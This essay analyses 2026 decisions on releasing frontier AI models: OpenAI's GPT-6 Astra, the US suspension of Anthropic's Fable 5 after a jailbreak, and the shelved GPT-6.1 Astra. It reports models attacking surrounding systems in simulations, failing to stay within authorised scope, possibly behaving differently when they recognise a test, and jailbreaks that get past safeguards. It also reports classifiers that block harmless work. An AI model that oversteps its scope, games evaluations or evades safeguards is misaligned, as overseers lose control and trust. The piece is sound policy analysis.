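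By 1 September, testing had confirmed the suspicion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate work led by experts, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

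Two days later OpenAI released the model, now named GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI could still release it because the framework permits release once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The pessimists had been right about what Astra could do, but the decision to release it depended on OpenAI's own judgment of how well the safeguards worked.

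OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection were meant to catch some of the requests Astra didn't refuse. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were absent, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a model with a true rate of about 3% could still make no attempts in 100 tests, for example. A model that recognised the simulation might also behave differently outside it.

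The caution delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks, and it still causes problems for users. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, although defenders of computer systems want those abilities as much as attackers do. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also mistakenly interrupt legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security.

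These mistakes are at least easy to notice. A programmer whose task stops halfway knows it at once and can complain, whereas a patient may never learn that a regulator delayed a useful drug. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and it plans to adjust them. Optimists can therefore influence the standard after a restricted release in ways they couldn't if the company had withheld the model.

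### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. The company had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand and got its approval, according to a person close to Anthropic quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

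Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop supplying both versions to foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that officials had given it 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone.

In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick gave as his reason the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. At first the public had to rely largely on Anthropic's account because, as Just Security pointed out, the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis.

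Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), arguing that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It argued that governments would essentially halt all new releases if they recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak.

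More than 80 security experts signed an open letter against the restrictions within two days, and nearly 150 had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen a copy of Amazon's findings, said they involved defensive work and that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. These were optimist objections, although Anthropic itself often warns about AI and had earlier withheld a Mythos model from wide release because of its hacking abilities.

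Some evidence supported the government's position. On launch day, a tester from Britain's AI Security Institute reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim that nobody had completed one, but it made the fear of a worse jailbreak reasonable. Officials quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also said the company had dismissed their concerns. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said officials had given no details in their first call.

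The administration answered one critic poorly. Anthropic had brought in a leading security researcher to assess Amazon's concerns, and Axios reports that officials then portrayed the researcher as a "radical Democrat". Giddings and Mangano answered Plaga's warning about black holes much better, by identifying the step in the argument that they thought was wrong.

### What was known when Fable 5 returned

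The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had tested other models on the tasks from Amazon's report. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

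If these results are right, Amazon's finding was very weak evidence that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous, because a harmless model would have been about as likely to produce the same result. Anthropic has a stake in the conclusion, but others can easily repeat its comparison, and Moussouris had independently called the work defensive. The comparison doesn't show that Fable 5's safeguards would withstand a better jailbreak.

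A short suspension to check for that could have been sensible. But Anthropic claimed on the first evening that other models could do the same things, and testing that claim probably didn't require 18 days. Officials could have set a review date or specified which result would restore access.

It is still unclear why the Trump administration lifted its export restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, but Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had satisfied him (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.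 Anthropic said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The suspension cut off a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. The classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming more often.

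Anthropic already blocked many requests that it knew were probably harmless, to leave what it calls a safety margin. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. Then only about one in 200 blocked requests is harmful. The margin is worthwhile if letting a harmful request through is more than about 200 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. In both a certification panel's decisions and those that software makes millions of times a day, one kind of mistake can be much worse than the other.

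The legal process made it easier to block Fable 5 than to permit it. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to. According to S&P Global (2026), the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but needn't approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement. Export experts told Reuters that the law might not apply, because foreign users access AI models remotely and companies don't usually export them.

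Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, besides restricting Fable 5, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. That arrangement is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow it.

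Anthropic later proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill an attacker needs and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison is correct. A published scale would let optimists and pessimists argue about the same questions, though the companies writing this one would also be subject to it.

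### GPT-6.1 Astra and the decision to carry on

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved the release in September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The model was still unreleased in early October. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when confident that additional safeguards were in place.

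Weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it was much better at staying within its authorised scope. A panel therefore shouldn't assume that a new version is safe because the previous one passed.

| Decision | Default when evidence was inconclusive | Who could block | Whose objection took effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | treat as High and add safeguards | OpenAI's leaders or board | staff who couldn't rule out the danger | stricter refusals in biology |
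| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | treat as possibly Critical and tighten controls | OpenAI's leaders or board | OpenAI's testers and the experts it consulted | several weeks' delay and interrupted work |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | suspend until officials were satisfied | the Commerce Secretary | Amazon's researchers | 18 days offline and more false alarms |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | withhold until the company has confidence in it | OpenAI's leaders or board | OpenAI's internal testers | no public release in October as planned |

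Anthropic had moved in the other direction in February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The same evidence of danger could now lead to a pause or not, depending on the size of that lead.

There is a reasonable argument for this change. In Tan's model of a race, a company that stops alone loses the prize and gains almost no safety. But if every leading company reasons this way, none will pause unless it is well ahead. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The framework requires OpenAI to announce that it is relaxing them, to remain more protective than the rival, and to judge that relaxing them won't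 meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He can consistently think a general slowdown is too strict and still regard a particular model as unsafe. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without an industry-wide rule, which gives his position some support. But Anthropic's revision shows that a company can also withdraw a voluntary commitment when keeping it puts the company at a competitive disadvantage.

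### Auditors and safety cases

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, unlike the bans some legislators have proposed.

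An outside auditor could be an improvement, because OpenAI promises independent testing under its framework only when it thinks a model needs it and suitable testers are available. But appointing an auditor doesn't determine what happens if the auditor finds a model unsafe and the chief executive disagrees, or if the auditor thinks the safeguards are needlessly strict. The accord isn't binding, so the auditor's objection presumably couldn't stop a company from releasing the model.

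Companies could at least record such disagreements in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each. Engineers call a reason to doubt one of these claims a defeater. A good safety case lists its defeaters and either answers each one or counts it as remaining risk.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that companies now produce these documents so quickly, sometimes with AI, that the people who sign them may not understand them. One of the two additions they propose is an account of why the argument is good enough. This account must identify any simplifications and show that they are close enough to the truth, compare the argument with outside opinion, and explain any lack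 of consensus.

The other addition is a personal statement in which the decision maker claims to understand enough to make the decision. She supports this by showing that she can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. She also lists what she doesn't understand and says whether it matters.

Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wants an AI system to write its code, and to the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Doing so led them to improve the safety argument and the system design. But they haven't tried the tests of understanding on decision makers, so it isn't clear how well those would work under a 90-minute deadline. The method also can't guarantee that anyone will understand a very advanced AI, though they suggest it would be useful to discover that no one does.

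Requiring developers to explain disagreement is much better than requiring them to eliminate it, which is in effect what the Philippine court did with Golden Rice. Under the first requirement, the developer has to say what the objectors fear and why the system is safe enough anyway, and a panel can judge the answer.

Safety cases still suit pessimists better than optimists, because the main claim is that the system is safe and most objections will be reasons to doubt it. An expert who thinks a refusal is too strict has no obvious claim to dispute. A panel could correct this by requiring anyone who wants to block a system to write a case for blocking it. For Fable 5, Commerce would have had to claim that the jailbreak exposed abilities that other models lacked, and Anthropic could have recorded its comparison with those models as a defeater to that claim on the first evening.
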